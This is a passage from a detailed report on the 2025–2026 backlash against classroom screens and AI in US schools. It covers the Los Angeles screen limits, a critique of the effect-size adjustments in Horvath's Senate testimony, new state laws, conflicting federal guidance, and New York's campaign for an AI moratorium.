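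| 2nd and 3rd | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week | November 2026 | 40–65 minutes (elementary) |
| 4th and 5th | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week | November 2026 | 40–65 minutes (elementary) |
| 6th to 8th | 60 minutes a week per subject, 360 in total | January 2027 | 110–172 minutes (secondary) |
| 9th to 12th | 90 minutes a week per subject, 600 in total | January 2027 | 110–172 minutes (secondary) |

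If the district's averages are right, second and third graders will have to cut their use by at least half. High school students may hardly notice the change, since 600 minutes a week is 120 minutes a day.

The limits for younger children also leave little room for i-Ready. The district had told students to spend about 90 minutes a week on its lessons. A third grader who did so would have 10 minutes left for everything else, and a fifth grader would have an hour. Schools will probably have to cut back on i-Ready or give up most other software in those grades. That would please Mernick, but cutting back on i-Ready would make it harder for students to get the amount of practice associated with higher scores.

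K-12 Dive (2026) and Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LAUSD adopts sweeping school screen time limits for upcoming academic year* give a much higher limit of 60 minutes a day for grades 2 to 5. They may have relied on a version of the policy from before Melvoin's amendment. Good Morning America's *LA school district approves new screen time limits for students* (2026) gives the same limit as Dale and Yu.

The policy blocks YouTube, social media and streaming services unless a teacher approves their use. Melvoin acknowledged that YouTube has plenty of good teaching material. But he objected to the advertisements, the extra screen time and the way autoplay leads students from one video to the next. To carry out the policy, the district expected to spend up to $4.25 million on laptop carts and $1 million a year on software that tracks screen time and blocks content. Melvoin told PBS News Hour's *Why school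 districts are limiting screen time for students* (2026) that teachers would not have to keep logs and that the aim was not to punish anyone.

### The research cited for the limits

The resolution relied mainly on health research. It cited the American Academy of Pediatrics, an association of children's doctors, which links excessive screen time to problems including anxiety, poor eyesight, shorter attention spans and lower academic achievement. It also cited a federal finding that half of teenagers spend at least four hours a day on screens, and research linking addictive use of short videos to social anxiety. These passages appear in Government Technology's *LAUSD to Minimize Screen Time, Encourage Pen and Paper Work*.

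According to Trotta, the authors cited research in which children aged 8 to 11 who exceeded screen-time recommendations scored lower on cognitive assessments and were at higher risk of obesity. The cognitive finding closely matches a 2018 study by Walsh, Barnes and colleagues of 4,524 American children in that age range. That study's main outcome was cognition, so the obesity claim probably came from somewhere else.

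Walsh and colleagues checked whether each child met recommendations for sleep, exercise and recreational screen time, which for screens meant no more than two hours a day. Children who met only the screen recommendation scored 4.25 points higher on a set of thinking tests than children who met none of the three. If the scores were on the tests' usual scale, which has a standard deviation of 15, then:

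effect size = 4.25 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.28

That is a fairly large difference, but it concerns leisure. The children came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which follows thousands of American children over many years. *Screen time and problem behaviors in children*, which uses the same project's data, counts the time children reported spending on television and films, online videos, video games, texting, social media and video chats, none of which is classwork such as a math lesson on an iPad. According to Science News' *Survey raises worries about how screen time affects kids’ brains*, the children averaged 3.6 hours a day of such use, several times what the district reported for elementary classrooms.

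Like the PISA surveys, the study can't show that screens lowered anyone's score. As Fortune (2018) noted, children who do better on such tests may be less likely to spend their time on screens.

The type of use may also matter. In *Associations between duration and type of electronic screen use and cognition*, children who watched the most television and online video, or used the most social media, had lower cognitive scores than those who did so least. Heavy video game players did not. This is only a correlation, but it supports blocking YouTube more than it supports counting the minutes a child spends writing an essay. A student who watches makeup tutorials on a school Chromebook is doing much the same thing as the children in these studies.

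Elizabeth Keren-Kolb, an education researcher at the University of Michigan, made a similar objection in Scientific American. She said that in most of the research, excessive use meant more than five or six hours of passive entertainment at a stretch, which is very different from using a laptop to gather information or write a paper.

The cognitive evidence for a complete ban in the youngest grades is even weaker. *Physical activity, sedentary behavior, and cognitive function in children and adolescents* describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 6,922 children under six. It found no significant overall link between the amount of screen time and executive function, which covers skills such as planning and self-control. What the children watched and whether they took an active part mattered more. The board could still prefer that five-year-olds spend the school day playing and talking to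 one another, as several members said, but that preference is a value judgment about childhood and isn't based on test scores.

The district's research office addressed learning more directly, telling the board that access to a device does not improve academic results without adult supervision and engagement. This is consistent with the Peruvian trials, but it does not show that 20 minutes a day is better than 40.

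### Exemptions and objections

Critics of the April resolution warned that screen limits could harm students with disabilities who need a device to read, write or speak. The board had told staff to consider a student's disability category when setting limits. The June policy goes further, allowing unrestricted use when a disability makes it necessary. *LAUSD's youngest students will start a screen-free school year* (Dale and Yu, 2026) reports that in the youngest grades this covers technology required by an IEP or a 504 plan. The May draft also kept digital support for students learning English. Other exceptions cover required tests, the district's online school, and subjects that depend on computers, such as graphic design.

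The exemptions helped teachers less. Stephanie Levinson, who has taught at San Fernando Elementary for 28 years, was preparing for a combined class in which first graders could not use devices and second graders could use them for 20 minutes a day. She used to have some children work on ABCmouse, a learning program, while she taught others in small groups. Less than two weeks before teachers returned in August, she had no further guidance. In the spring, *Questions We Should Be Asking About LAUSD’s New Screen Time Resolution*, a Teamsters Local 2010 newsletter for the district's school administrators, had complained that schools too often have to "build the plane while flying it."

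Rocío Rivas, the board's vice president, voted for the policy but feared that schools would count minutes instead of judging what students had learned, and that teachers would assign fewer multimedia projects. Tracy Weeks of Instructure and Richard Culatta, head of the education technology association ISTE+ASCD, both objected to treating all screen time alike. Culatta wanted the district to set principles for good use instead.

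The equity objection is harder to answer. Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother whose family shares one computer, told the board she didn't want the children to lose tools that could help them read. Staff replied that families could still borrow a device for a child of any age. Melvoin argued that children from poorer families already spend more time on screens outside school and so would benefit most from lessons without them. He may be right about the hours, but watching television at home doesn't teach a child to type. Levinson, whose students mostly come from low-income families, worried that they would fall behind children with computers at home.

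Schools Beyond Screens had wanted stricter limits. Bridie Lee, one of its leaders, had asked for them in every grade from the start of the school year, and another parent wanted the screen ban to extend to fifth grade. At the June meeting, Byock and other parents also asked for a moratorium on AI until a new district committee could offer guidance. The board did not adopt one that day. When Lee came to a September meeting to ask for one, administrators had already blocked student AI use, Education Week reported.

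## Early to mid 2026: Congress, states and researchers argue over classroom technology

While the Los Angeles parents were pressing their school board, the argument over classroom technology spread across the country. In January 2026 the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath told a US Senate committee that the technology was making children learn less. A clip of his testimony got more than two million views on YouTube, and sixteen states proposed or passed related laws, according to TeachersFirst's *Let’s Talk About What the Research on K12 EdTech Actually Shows*. By the end of August, two federal departments had given schools conflicting advice.

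### Horvath's case against classroom screens

The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on January 15. The committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Screen Time Hearing*, lists three other witnesses: the psychologist Jean Twenge, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky, and Emily Cherkin, a former teacher who campaigns against the overuse of technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Committee United in Support of Limiting Kids’ Screen Time* (2026) reports that senators from both parties criticized the time children spend on computers.

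Horvath co-founded an educational consulting company, Learning Made Easy, and wrote a book against classroom technology, *The Digital Delusion*. According to Klein and Langreo (2026), he told the senators that it didn't matter how big a screen was or who had bought it. He is more careful in *Written Testimony*, where he accepts that "tightly constrained" practice programs can teach basic skills but argues that screens slow learning and weaken memory in most core subjects.

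He begins by saying that cognitive performance rose for most of the twentieth century, leveled off in the mid-2000s, and then fell in many Western countries as devices spread through schools. Many other things changed over those years, including phones and social media, and the dates of the decline and the spread of school devices don't match very well. Nearly all American schools started or greatly expanded one-to-one device programs in the past five to six years, according to *The Ed-Tech Backlash Is Here. What It Means for Schools* (Klein and Langreo, 2026). The decline had been going on for about 15 years by then, although many schools had shared computers long before.

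Horvath also cites international tests, writing that more computer time in class consistently goes with lower PISA scores. He reports similar patterns in TIMSS (math and science) and PIRLS (reading). These are again only correlations. His account of PISA also conflicts with the OECD's finding that students who used devices for learning for up to an hour a day did better than those who used none. Horvath calls that advantage an illusion. He says that when the tests moved from paper to computers, students who rarely used computers lost points because the format was unfamiliar. That could explain some of the gap, but TeachersFirst objects that he ignores the OECD's distinction between using devices for learning and for leisure, which matters a great deal for the heaviest users.

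He writes that students on classroom devices are off task for up to 38 minutes of every hour, but his source is a 2014 study of laptops in large lecture classes. That setting is very different from one where a third grader does math on a tablet with a teacher nearby.

Horvath argues that screens harm learning by disrupting attention. Citing research on multitasking and distraction, he says people can't reliably pursue two goals at once, so each interruption takes time, causes errors and weakens memory. He then argues that digital platforms train students to check, scroll and switch, and that the habit carries over to schoolwork even when the software is educational. He cites no study for this second argument, and it fits poorly with his own figures, in which tutoring programs do better than any other kind of technology.

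### Subtracting 0.42

Horvath's table of effect sizes, which looks like the most damaging part of his testimony, summarizes 398 meta-analyses covering 21,155 studies. The published average effect of classroom technology was positive, at +0.29 standard deviations. The table gives −0.13 because Horvath subtracted 0.42 from every result, as he explains in a note under it. He takes 0.42 to be the average effect of ordinary classroom teaching, a benchmark from John Hattie, an education researcher known for combining thousands of studies into rankings of what works in schools.

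The table below restores the published figures by adding 0.42 back.

| Technology or group | Studies | Published effect | Horvath's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classroom technology | 21,155 | +0.29 | −0.13 |
| Elementary grades | 781 | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Secondary grades | 745 | +0.31 | −0.11 |
| Mathematics | 3,479 | +0.33 | −0.09 |
| Literacy | 1,109 | +0.33 | −0.09 |
| One-to-one laptops | 162 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
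| Online and distance learning | 1,767 | +0.20 | −0.22 |
| Disadvantaged students | 195 | +0.16 | −0.26 |
| Students with learning disorders | 245 | +0.47 | +0.05 |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 283 | +0.52 | +0.10 |

Whether the subtraction makes sense depends on what each study compared. Suppose that students in ordinary lessons improve by 0.42 standard deviations over a year, while students whose lessons include a math program improve by 0.71. Then:

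published effect = 0.71 − 0.42 = 0.29

Horvath's figure = 0.29 − 0.42 = −0.13

The students with the program learned more, but the adjusted figure makes it look as if they learned less, because it subtracts the effect of ordinary teaching twice. The adjustment would be reasonable for a study with no comparison group. If students using a program improved by 0.29 over a year in which ordinary students improve by 0.42, the program would look like a poor choice. Hattie's collection includes studies with and without comparison groups, so subtracting 0.42 from all their results can't be right.

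The benchmark is also less ordinary than Horvath suggests, because it is roughly the average of all the influences on achievement that Hattie reviewed, and many of those were special programs. Hattie's figure for smaller classes is about 0.21, so the same subtraction would make small classes look harmful.

Even with the subtraction, some of the negative results are too uncertain to count as evidence of harm. Horvath gives the overall figure a standard error of 0.09, which measures its uncertainty. Then:

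95 percent range = −0.13 ± (1.96 × 0.09) ≈ −0.31 to +0.05

That range includes zero. The laptop result is clearly below his benchmark, but the published effect of +0.12 is a small gain, close to the 0.16 that Zheng and colleagues found for one-to-one programs.

Horvath makes a good point that schools should compare laptops with other things they could buy with the money, rather than with buying nothing. He also argues that education research tends to inflate positive effects because many studies lack a rigorous baseline. Both are good reasons to demand better trials, but neither shows that a small gain is actually a loss.

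Sparks, who works in the ed tech industry, objects in *Edtech is worth fighting for (2 of 2)* that a laptop is "an instructional medium, not an instructional intervention." He adds that Hattie's own chapter on technology reports generally positive effects. The first objection is a fair criticism of the overall average, which combines online courses, tutoring programs and much else. It is a weaker criticism of the laptop figure, because districts that bought a device for every child were treating the device as the intervention.

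Horvath does not appear to have answered Sparks or TeachersFirst directly. He used the benchmark again in February, when he repeated the same passage in his *Written Testimony* to Vermont's legislature (Horvath, 2026).

His case for paper and handwriting is stronger because those studies compare two ways of doing the same task. He reports a disadvantage of 0.16 standard deviations for reading on screens, close to the 0.21 that Delgado and colleagues found. For typing notes instead of writing them by hand, he reports a disadvantage of 0.21. He cites his own book for both of his figures. These results are a reason to print long texts and have students take notes by hand, but they are weak evidence about programs that check arithmetic.

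Horvath's recommendations to Congress were fairly moderate, and districts could adopt most of them without removing any laptops. He asked for independent trials before schools adopt federally funded products on a large scale, stronger limits on tracking children, and public disclosure of the evidence behind purchases. He proposed screen limits only for early education programs with federal support.

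### Quality or minutes

Two days before the hearing, a coalition of education and library organizations defended school technology in a letter to the committee. CoSN (2026), an association of school technology officials, posted the letter. The fullest reply came from ISTE+ASCD, the main ed tech association, which prepared a review of the evidence for its June conference. Its chief executive, Richard Culatta, told Klein (2026), in *Tech Backlash Prompts Responses From Leader of Top Ed-Tech Group*, that his team had examined ten years of research, perhaps 100 or more peer-reviewed studies. He wanted to give schools something to tell parents who had read that technology lowers test scores.

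ISTE+ASCD's *A Summary of Evidence for Technology in Education* argues that results depend on how well companies design products and how well schools use them. A well-designed product builds on how people learn and avoids giving students extra mental work that gets in the way. Teachers need training, and the software has to match the curriculum. The association also warns against applying research on social media or entertainment to software designed for teaching.

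Its most persuasive finding is that students with disabilities, students learning English and students below grade level often gain more than others from well-designed tools. Culatta described meeting a severely dyslexic student at the top of his graduating class who said he would have dropped out without technology. Horvath's table partly supports this finding. Students with learning disorders do well in it even after the subtraction, but disadvantaged students have a published gain of only 0.16.

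Ashley McBride, who leads digital learning at North Carolina's education department, makes a similar case in ISTE+ASCD's *What the Screen Time Debate Misses About EdTech* (2026). She points out that a 2019 study often cited against screens linked lower achievement mainly to television and video games. She also cites research showing that people find an explanation more convincing when it mentions neuroscience, even if the neuroscience is irrelevant.

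McBride concedes that devices alone don't reliably raise achievement and that replacing a paper worksheet with a digital one doesn't change the learning. But she says one-to-one programs often show better results later, as teachers adjust. The ten-year study in Peru found no such improvement, although the teachers there had hardly changed their lessons.

Culatta wants schools to set limits "based on quality, not based on the clock." He also says that time limits harm children, but no trial has tested that claim.

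His approach also requires someone to judge quality, but Christopher Saldaña, an education policy researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that districts can't afford to check companies' claims and that no central authority does it for them. The country has about 13,000 districts, and the industry took in $48 billion in 2024.

Parents who hear that quality matters more than minutes of use could reasonably ask who has checked the quality. According to Instructure, which sells classroom software, about 40 percent of products built for education have evidence that fits one of the four levels in federal education law, compared with 2 percent of general consumer tools. The lowest level requires only a research-based reason to think a product should work, and about 60 percent of products built for education don't meet even that.

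### Who controls the software

The National Education Policy Center (NEPC) had been criticizing commercial technology in schools long before Horvath's testimony. Faith Boninger, who co-directs its research on commercialism, told Vermont legislators that software makes teaching decisions through algorithms that schools can't examine, even when they pilot it before buying. She warned that once a district depends on a product, dropping it can cost too much.

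Boninger also worried about what happens to children's data. According to NEPC, companies can keep data forever once they have removed students' names, and a company that is sold passes its data to the new owner. Even if a company behaves well, its subcontractors may not. The Los Angeles chatbot "Ed" is an example, if the former AllHere engineer's allegations are true.

Boninger and T. Philip Nichols of Baylor University recommend that schools limit screen time, especially in the lower grades, and that districts decide how they want to teach before choosing software. They argue that states should set up an independent body to vet products and write a standard contract that protects students. Such bodies would address the problem Saldaña describes and make ISTE+ASCD's argument about quality much stronger.

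Utah's State Board of Education looked into classroom software that came with privacy agreements, Scientific American reports. It found that 61 percent of the products passed students' data to third parties, and 36 percent passed it to advertisers. The advertiser figure is more worrying because third parties can include harmless ones, such as companies that rent out servers. The privacy agreements evidently weren't enough to keep children's data away from advertisers.

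### Utah, Alabama and the other states

In March 2026, Utah and Alabama became the first states to limit classroom screens, according to Scientific American. Both laws are narrower than that description suggests.

Utah's classroom technology law received 68 yes votes in the state House, according to FastDemocracy's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), and the governor signed it on March 18. The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) defines "screen-time" as using a device in class without instruction, guidance or interaction from a teacher or other school staff. That is narrower than the ban described in news reports, which said the law barred screens from kindergarten through third grade, with exceptions for computer science and testing. Under the definition, a second grader doing a tablet lesson with a teacher's guidance isn't having screen time, but a child using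 a math program alone while the teacher works with another group would be.

The limits belong to a model policy that the state board had to publish by December 1, 2026. Districts have until July 1, 2027, to adopt it or write their own version with a similar structure, and the state's model applies to any district that does neither. The model must include these rules:

| Grades | Main rules in Utah's model policy |
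|---|---|
| Kindergarten to 3rd | No unguided screen time, with exceptions for computer science and state tests; no school devices at home; no homework that needs the internet |
| 4th to 6th, in elementary schools | Devices only under direct teacher supervision and for a defined academic purpose; no school devices at home; no homework that needs the internet |
| Middle school | School devices go home only if a parent agrees in writing |
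| High school | School devices may go home unless a parent objects |

The law sets no daily time limit for any grade. It exempts uses in a student's IEP or 504 plan, online schools, and courses that depend on technology. It also requires districts to make sure a product has educational value and no distracting features before students use it, but provides no money for the work. Utah has therefore adopted something close to Culatta's principle, but districts still have to work out who will check the products.

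Utah's law also requires the model policy to stop students from using generative AI for academic work unless a teacher approves it for a specific purpose, and to stop teachers from letting it grade work on its own. Schools must tell parents in writing when they use generative AI for teaching. But the law encourages teachers to use AI and lets high schools offer a supervised course in which students experiment with it.

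Another new Utah law lets parents see which websites their child visits on a school device and for how long, according to Fairbanks, who writes for the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank that supported the law. Parents in Los Angeles had been arguing with their district over this kind of information.

Alabama's law bars all screen time for children under two in child care and requires state agencies to set standards for early childhood programs, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Senate passes bill to limit screen time in early childhood education* (2026). MultiState, which tracks state legislation, notes that the law focuses heavily on children who haven't started kindergarten. A similar law would not have helped the parents in Los Angeles who objected to Chromebooks in eighth grade.

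Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, signed a law limiting digital instruction in elementary school to 60 minutes a day. Culatta said in June that 414 bills to limit technology were moving through state legislatures. K-12 Dive (2026) found that at least six states had put limits or bans on classroom screen time into effect that year. Most bills never become law, so the count of states is the better guide to what changed in classrooms.

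### Two federal departments disagree

On May 20, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published an advisory on screen time from the Surgeon General's office, although the country had no confirmed surgeon general at the time. The advisory recommends that schools keep devices in computer labs, buy printed textbooks and assign work on paper whenever possible. It makes exceptions for students with IEPs, 504 plans or medical needs. *Surgeon General Issues Advisory on Screen Time* (2026), from AASA, the school superintendents' association, notes that the advisory has no legal force.

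HHS's *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026) acknowledges that officials did not conduct a formal systematic review and that most of the evidence is observational, but argues that children can't wait for certainty. Most of the evidence it cites on school performance concerns recreational screen use, some kinds of which are associated with lower grades. It also cites research showing that multitasking with digital media in class harms attention and test scores, but this is a weak reason to replace a digital reading program with a workbook. The warning asks researchers for long-term studies of classroom technology, which is the evidence it would need to support its advice on textbooks and computer labs.

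The advisory also lists higher test scores as a possible benefit of phone bans, but the national study of phone pouches published the same month does not support this.

The Education Department took a different position on August 20. Kirsten Baesler, its top official for elementary and secondary schools, wrote to educators that they should ask whether technology improves learning instead of looking only at screen time. She agreed that recreational screen use was a concern but distinguished it from good teaching software. Klein (2026), in *It’s About Quality Tech Use, Not Screen Time*, reports that Baesler also pointed to contracts that pay companies based partly on whether students learn more. According to THE Journal's *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026), the department wants companies to test their products in independent evaluations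 and randomized trials, and to minimize unnecessary screen exposure.

Baesler's distinction fits the research better, including much of what HHS cites. Her letter is also convenient for an administration that has promoted AI in schools. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to bring AI into K–12 education, and in March 2026 Melania Trump appeared with a humanoid robot and described a future robot teacher named Plato.

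Jean Claude Brizard, who runs the education technology nonprofit Digital Promise and used to lead Chicago's schools, told Klein that the letter would give a superintendent "some leverage" against pressure for time limits. But the letter is only advice, and Baesler wrote that states and communities should make these decisions with input from parents and teachers. Officials in New York and Los Angeles announced their AI limits 13 days later.

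### How widely the backlash spread

The campaign had the support of established groups such as Fairplay and some unlikely allies. The British actor Hugh Grant supports Close Screens, Open Minds, a nonprofit that wants to pause the spread of classroom technology. Oprah Winfrey has hosted critics of the technology on her podcast. According to Hess and Mehta in *Ed “Techlash” Is in Full Swing*, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and the conservative parents' group Moms for Liberty have joined forces against big technology companies.

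These allies have different goals. Frederick Hess, a policy researcher at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, blames companies and district leaders who spent years dismissing skeptics and only now talk about evidence. The journalist Jennifer Berkshire writes that in Massachusetts, parents worry about YouTube videos replacing story time, a teachers' union is bargaining for paper assignments, and administrators are trying to save money. In NEPC's *The Big Tech Backlash*, she also connects the movement to dislike of standardized tests, which students mostly take on computers. Canceling a few software contracts could satisfy the administrators and still leave the parents unhappy.

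The EdWeek Research Center surveyed 596 teachers and school and district leaders in February and March 2026. Sixty-one percent said that most parents thought schools used too much technology, while 37 percent said parents thought the amount was about right. These figures measure educators' impressions of parents' views, and educators probably hear more from parents who complain than from those who are content.

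Opinion differs from place to place. About 300 parents attended listening sessions in the Los Angeles district, and nearly all who spoke criticized screen use. But Jose Rivas, who teaches physics and engineering at a charter school elsewhere in Los Angeles County, had not heard any parent question the technology in his classroom. At a middle school in Sapulpa, Oklahoma, 70 percent of parents and 99 percent of staff told the school it used too much technology. About a third of its 45 teachers have since tried a day each week without devices.

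In the same EdWeek survey, 74 percent of educators said their districts had not cut spending on technology because of parents' complaints. Fifty-five percent said the technology helped academics and engagement, although more than half said it harmed students' behavior and well-being. Los Angeles was therefore unusual in how far it went, and unhappy parents alone can't explain why, since educators also reported them in many districts that did not cut spending.

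Horvath told NBC News in May that his argument spread because the anger was already there and people "needed the arguments," as Furze recounts in *AI and the Techlash*. After phones, Horvath said, "the next apple up the tree was always going to be ed tech," because parents who had got rid of phones realized they could object to Chromebooks too. If he is right, the research mainly gave already worried parents something to quote.

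Furze, who writes about AI in education, suggests that chatbots are taking the smartphone's place in warnings about children's minds. But Horvath's table has no category for generative AI, and findings about laptops or typed notes can't show what happens when a student asks a chatbot for help.

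## New York parents and teachers campaign for an AI moratorium, autumn 2025 to August 2026

The New York campaign was about AI from the start, while the Los Angeles parents began with iPads and Chromebooks and turned to AI later. In the fall of 2025, New York parents, teachers and advocacy groups formed the AI Moratorium (AIM) Coalition, which asked the city to pause generative AI in its public schools for two years. By the end of August 2026, city officials had dropped plans for an AI-themed high school, promised to rewrite their first AI rules and asked principals to stop buying software.

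### The coalition and its demand

Most of the groups in the coalition also campaign on other issues. The member list in Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026) includes campaigners for smaller classes, school funding, student privacy, racial justice and action on climate change. Two member groups belong to the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, Mayor Mamdani's political organization. Another, MORE-UFT, is a caucus of rank-and-file members of the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the city's main teachers' union.

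Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces (PACES) deals only with AI. Kelly Clancy, a writer and mother of three in Brooklyn, founded it because she couldn't find the information parents needed about AI in schools, she explains in *A Week Inside*. She also sits on a Community Education Council, one of the local parent bodies that advise the school system. By late March 2026, five of these councils had passed resolutions supporting a moratorium, according to the AI Moratorium Coalition (2026).

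Leonie Haimson, who runs Class Size Matters and co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, started the petition in December 2025. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, she called on the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI, and to suspend any AI that mines student data and student-facing AI already in schools, including AI built into a curriculum. During the two years, officials would work out how to assess AI's effects on learning, privacy and the environment. The city adopted a much narrower policy in September, a one-year moratorium that stops at eighth grade and leaves most teacher use alone.

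The petition grew steadily but never became very large. It had fewer than 1,000 signatures in February, more than 1,500 when the city published its draft rules on March 24, and more than 3,000 by late May. The last figure is about one signature for every 300 students in the system, and not all the signers were parents.

The campaigners sent Mayor Mamdani's transition team a memo asking for a moratorium within his first 100 days. When they rallied at City Hall in April, *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026) described them as his allies. They could also quote Mamdani's answer to a candidate survey, in which he called the AI policy of his predecessor, Eric Adams, "cavalier" and said that families and teachers would have a say in his own, according to the blog NYC Public School Parents (2026).

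### The panel that votes on contracts

Before the coalition existed, opponents of AI were already fighting individual purchases at the Panel for Educational Policy, the city's school board, which votes on school closures, major policies and contracts. The mayor appoints 13 of its 24 members and picks the chair from a list that state lawmakers supply, according to Chalkbeat's *Mayor Zohran Mamdani names 13 school board members* (2026). Parent leaders choose five members, and each of the five borough presidents appoints one.

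A mayor would normally win with 13 votes on the panel, but Mamdani didn't have them at first. In 2022, state lawmakers barred mayors from removing appointees for voting against City Hall. Adams left three of his seats empty toward the end of his term, so he lost his majority. Appointees' terms run until the end of June, so nearly all the mayoral members during Mamdani's first six months were Adams's choices.

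Campaigners used the panel's public meetings to argue against AI contracts one at a time. These are the main technology contracts they opposed or that later ran into the same doubts:

| Date | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI reading tutor, $1.9 million | City withdrew it |
| October 2025 | EPS (which sells Amira), Lumi and Kiddom | Panel did not approve them |
| April 2026 | Age of Learning, preschool to 2nd grade | Panel rejected it |
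| April 2026 | Kaplan digital learning products, $500,000 | Panel approved it |
| August 2026 | Oracle, $1.65 million | Panel rejected it |

Haimson (2025) reported the October result in *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night*, writing that the EPS contract had by then been withdrawn by officials or rejected by the panel three times. The campaigners have done well but have not won every vote. Kaplan got its contract even though it had recently added AI to its test preparation and suffered a data breach affecting 1.4 million people. Oracle did not get one, even though officials said its deal included no AI and supported a help center for more than 150,000 employees, Chalkbeat reported. By August the panel seems to have distrusted technology spending in general.

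Blocking a contract also didn't take the product out of classrooms. Before the city withdrew the $1.9 million proposal, the company had said that 46,000 students in 162 city schools were using its tutor, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024). City Comptroller Brad Lander had pressed for the withdrawal, but his office didn't answer when asked whether those schools should stop using it. Because schools make most software purchases themselves, the campaigners needed a citywide rule to stop students from using AI.

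### The March draft guidance

On March 24, 2026, Chancellor Samuels released the city's first AI guidance and gave the public 45 days to comment. The guidance centered on a traffic-light system for classifying uses of AI. New York City Public Schools (2026) recommended AI for tasks such as brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of routine messages. It prohibited AI for grading, counseling students, monitoring behavior and writing special education plans.

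Most of these uses concern staff. Student use got a yellow light, meaning teachers should be cautious in deciding how and when to allow it, according to Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026). A student could have one teacher who welcomed chatbots and another who treated them as cheating. The draft also made no distinction between a kindergartner and a high school senior, and it left out "cognitive offloading," the problem that most worried researchers. *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (Remapping Debate, 2026) reports that the city listed cognitive offloading and homework as topics still "under development" and promised to cover them within three months.

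The coalition rejected the draft the same day, pointing to the city's admission that nobody fully understands the long-term effects of AI on children. Katie Anskat, a high school teacher, objected that the department approved the tools but made teachers responsible for anything that went wrong.

A previous chancellor had appointed Haimson to an AI working group in June 2025 to help write safeguards, but she said the group never got to comment on the draft. The city said it had worked with an internal task force, a privacy group and an advisory council that included industry leaders. These were different bodies, so both accounts can be true. If so, the city consulted industry leaders but left out a group that included one of its best-known critics.

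By the May 8 deadline, the city had received more than 6,000 comments, 48 percent from educators and 42 percent from parents. Chalkbeat reported that the total later reached nearly 6,500. People who comment on a draft policy tend to feel strongly about it, so the comments aren't a poll of the city's parents. But the educators' share suggests that the backlash wasn't only a parents' movement.

### The AI high school

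The panel was due to vote on April 29 on a proposal to open the Next Generation Technology High School in Manhattan's Financial District in fall 2026. Samuels withdrew the proposal a few days earlier, and Clancy counted this as a victory for the campaign.

The school faced opposition for several reasons, including AI. Greg Faulkner, the panel's chair, said he would have voted against it because it would have selected students by their grades, according to *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Faulkner also described a meeting with more than 100 parents, held while the district leader was out of town promoting the school. The Broadsheet's *DOE on AI School in FiDi* (2026) reported that local families wanted the space for a popular middle school that hoped to add high school grades.

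Clancy wrote that the plan would have forced that middle school to close. The official listing in New York City Public Schools' *April 29, 2026* (2026) instead describes a new high school that would share the middle school's building.

Officials and panel members disagreed about why Samuels withdrew the school proposal. Faulkner said there was "almost no support" for the school on the panel, according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Advisory Panel Exerts Influence Over School Closures*. Mamdani denied that Samuels withdrew it to avoid losing the vote, and said families needed more time to discuss the proposal. Samuels said he wanted to finish the AI guidance first and might then return to the idea.

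The panel's meeting on April 29 became a hearing on AI anyway. More than 100 people testified over nearly seven hours, most of them against any AI in the classroom, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. Naveed Hasan, who represents Manhattan parents and is the panel's unofficial technology expert, had supported the AI high school. That night he said he now favored a two-year moratorium because the city needed time to deal with privacy and learning. NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026) reported that Debra Altman, who represents Staten Island parents, thought screen time was the bigger problem and wanted the panel to copy the resolution the Los Angeles board had passed eight days earlier.

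### Officials change course, May to August

Soon after that meeting, Samuels met the coalition, which gave him its petition and testimony from parents and teachers. On May 26 he told an audience at Bank Street College of Education that the city had "missed the mark." In Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026), he describes how his view changed. He had taken office in January thinking that AI was here and schools had to work out how to use it. He had expected families to fear it, but he heard anger instead, along with distrust of institutions and of education technology companies.

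Samuels was still considering much narrower limits than those in the September policy. He said the department was looking closely at restrictions for the youngest students, particularly those aged three to five, and that older students would need some exposure to AI.

Twenty-nine of the City Council's 51 members sent Mamdani and Samuels a letter on June 9 asking for a two-year moratorium, and the coalition rallied outside City Hall the same day. The members complained that the draft did too little to involve parents and teachers or to protect students' data, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it put a majority of the city's legislators behind the coalition's main demand. Two weeks later, nearly 500 artists, writers and actors signed another letter for the coalition, according to ArtDependence's *NYC Artists,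 Writers, and Creatives call for a Moratorium on AI* (2026).

At a Council hearing in late June, officials said they would not publish the final guidance that month as planned. Council member Eric Dinowitz introduced measures that would require annual reports on the AI tools approved for schools and quarterly reports on data breaches, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium* (2026).

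On July 6, Samuels emailed principals asking them to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) called this the most concrete step the city had yet taken. Samuels exempted software that schools needed for required services or for opening in September. Many schools have to reorder their programs every year, so the pause could affect software they had long used, including programs for grades and attendance. One Manhattan principal complained that schools had already set their budgets and planned extra help for struggling students around particular programs.

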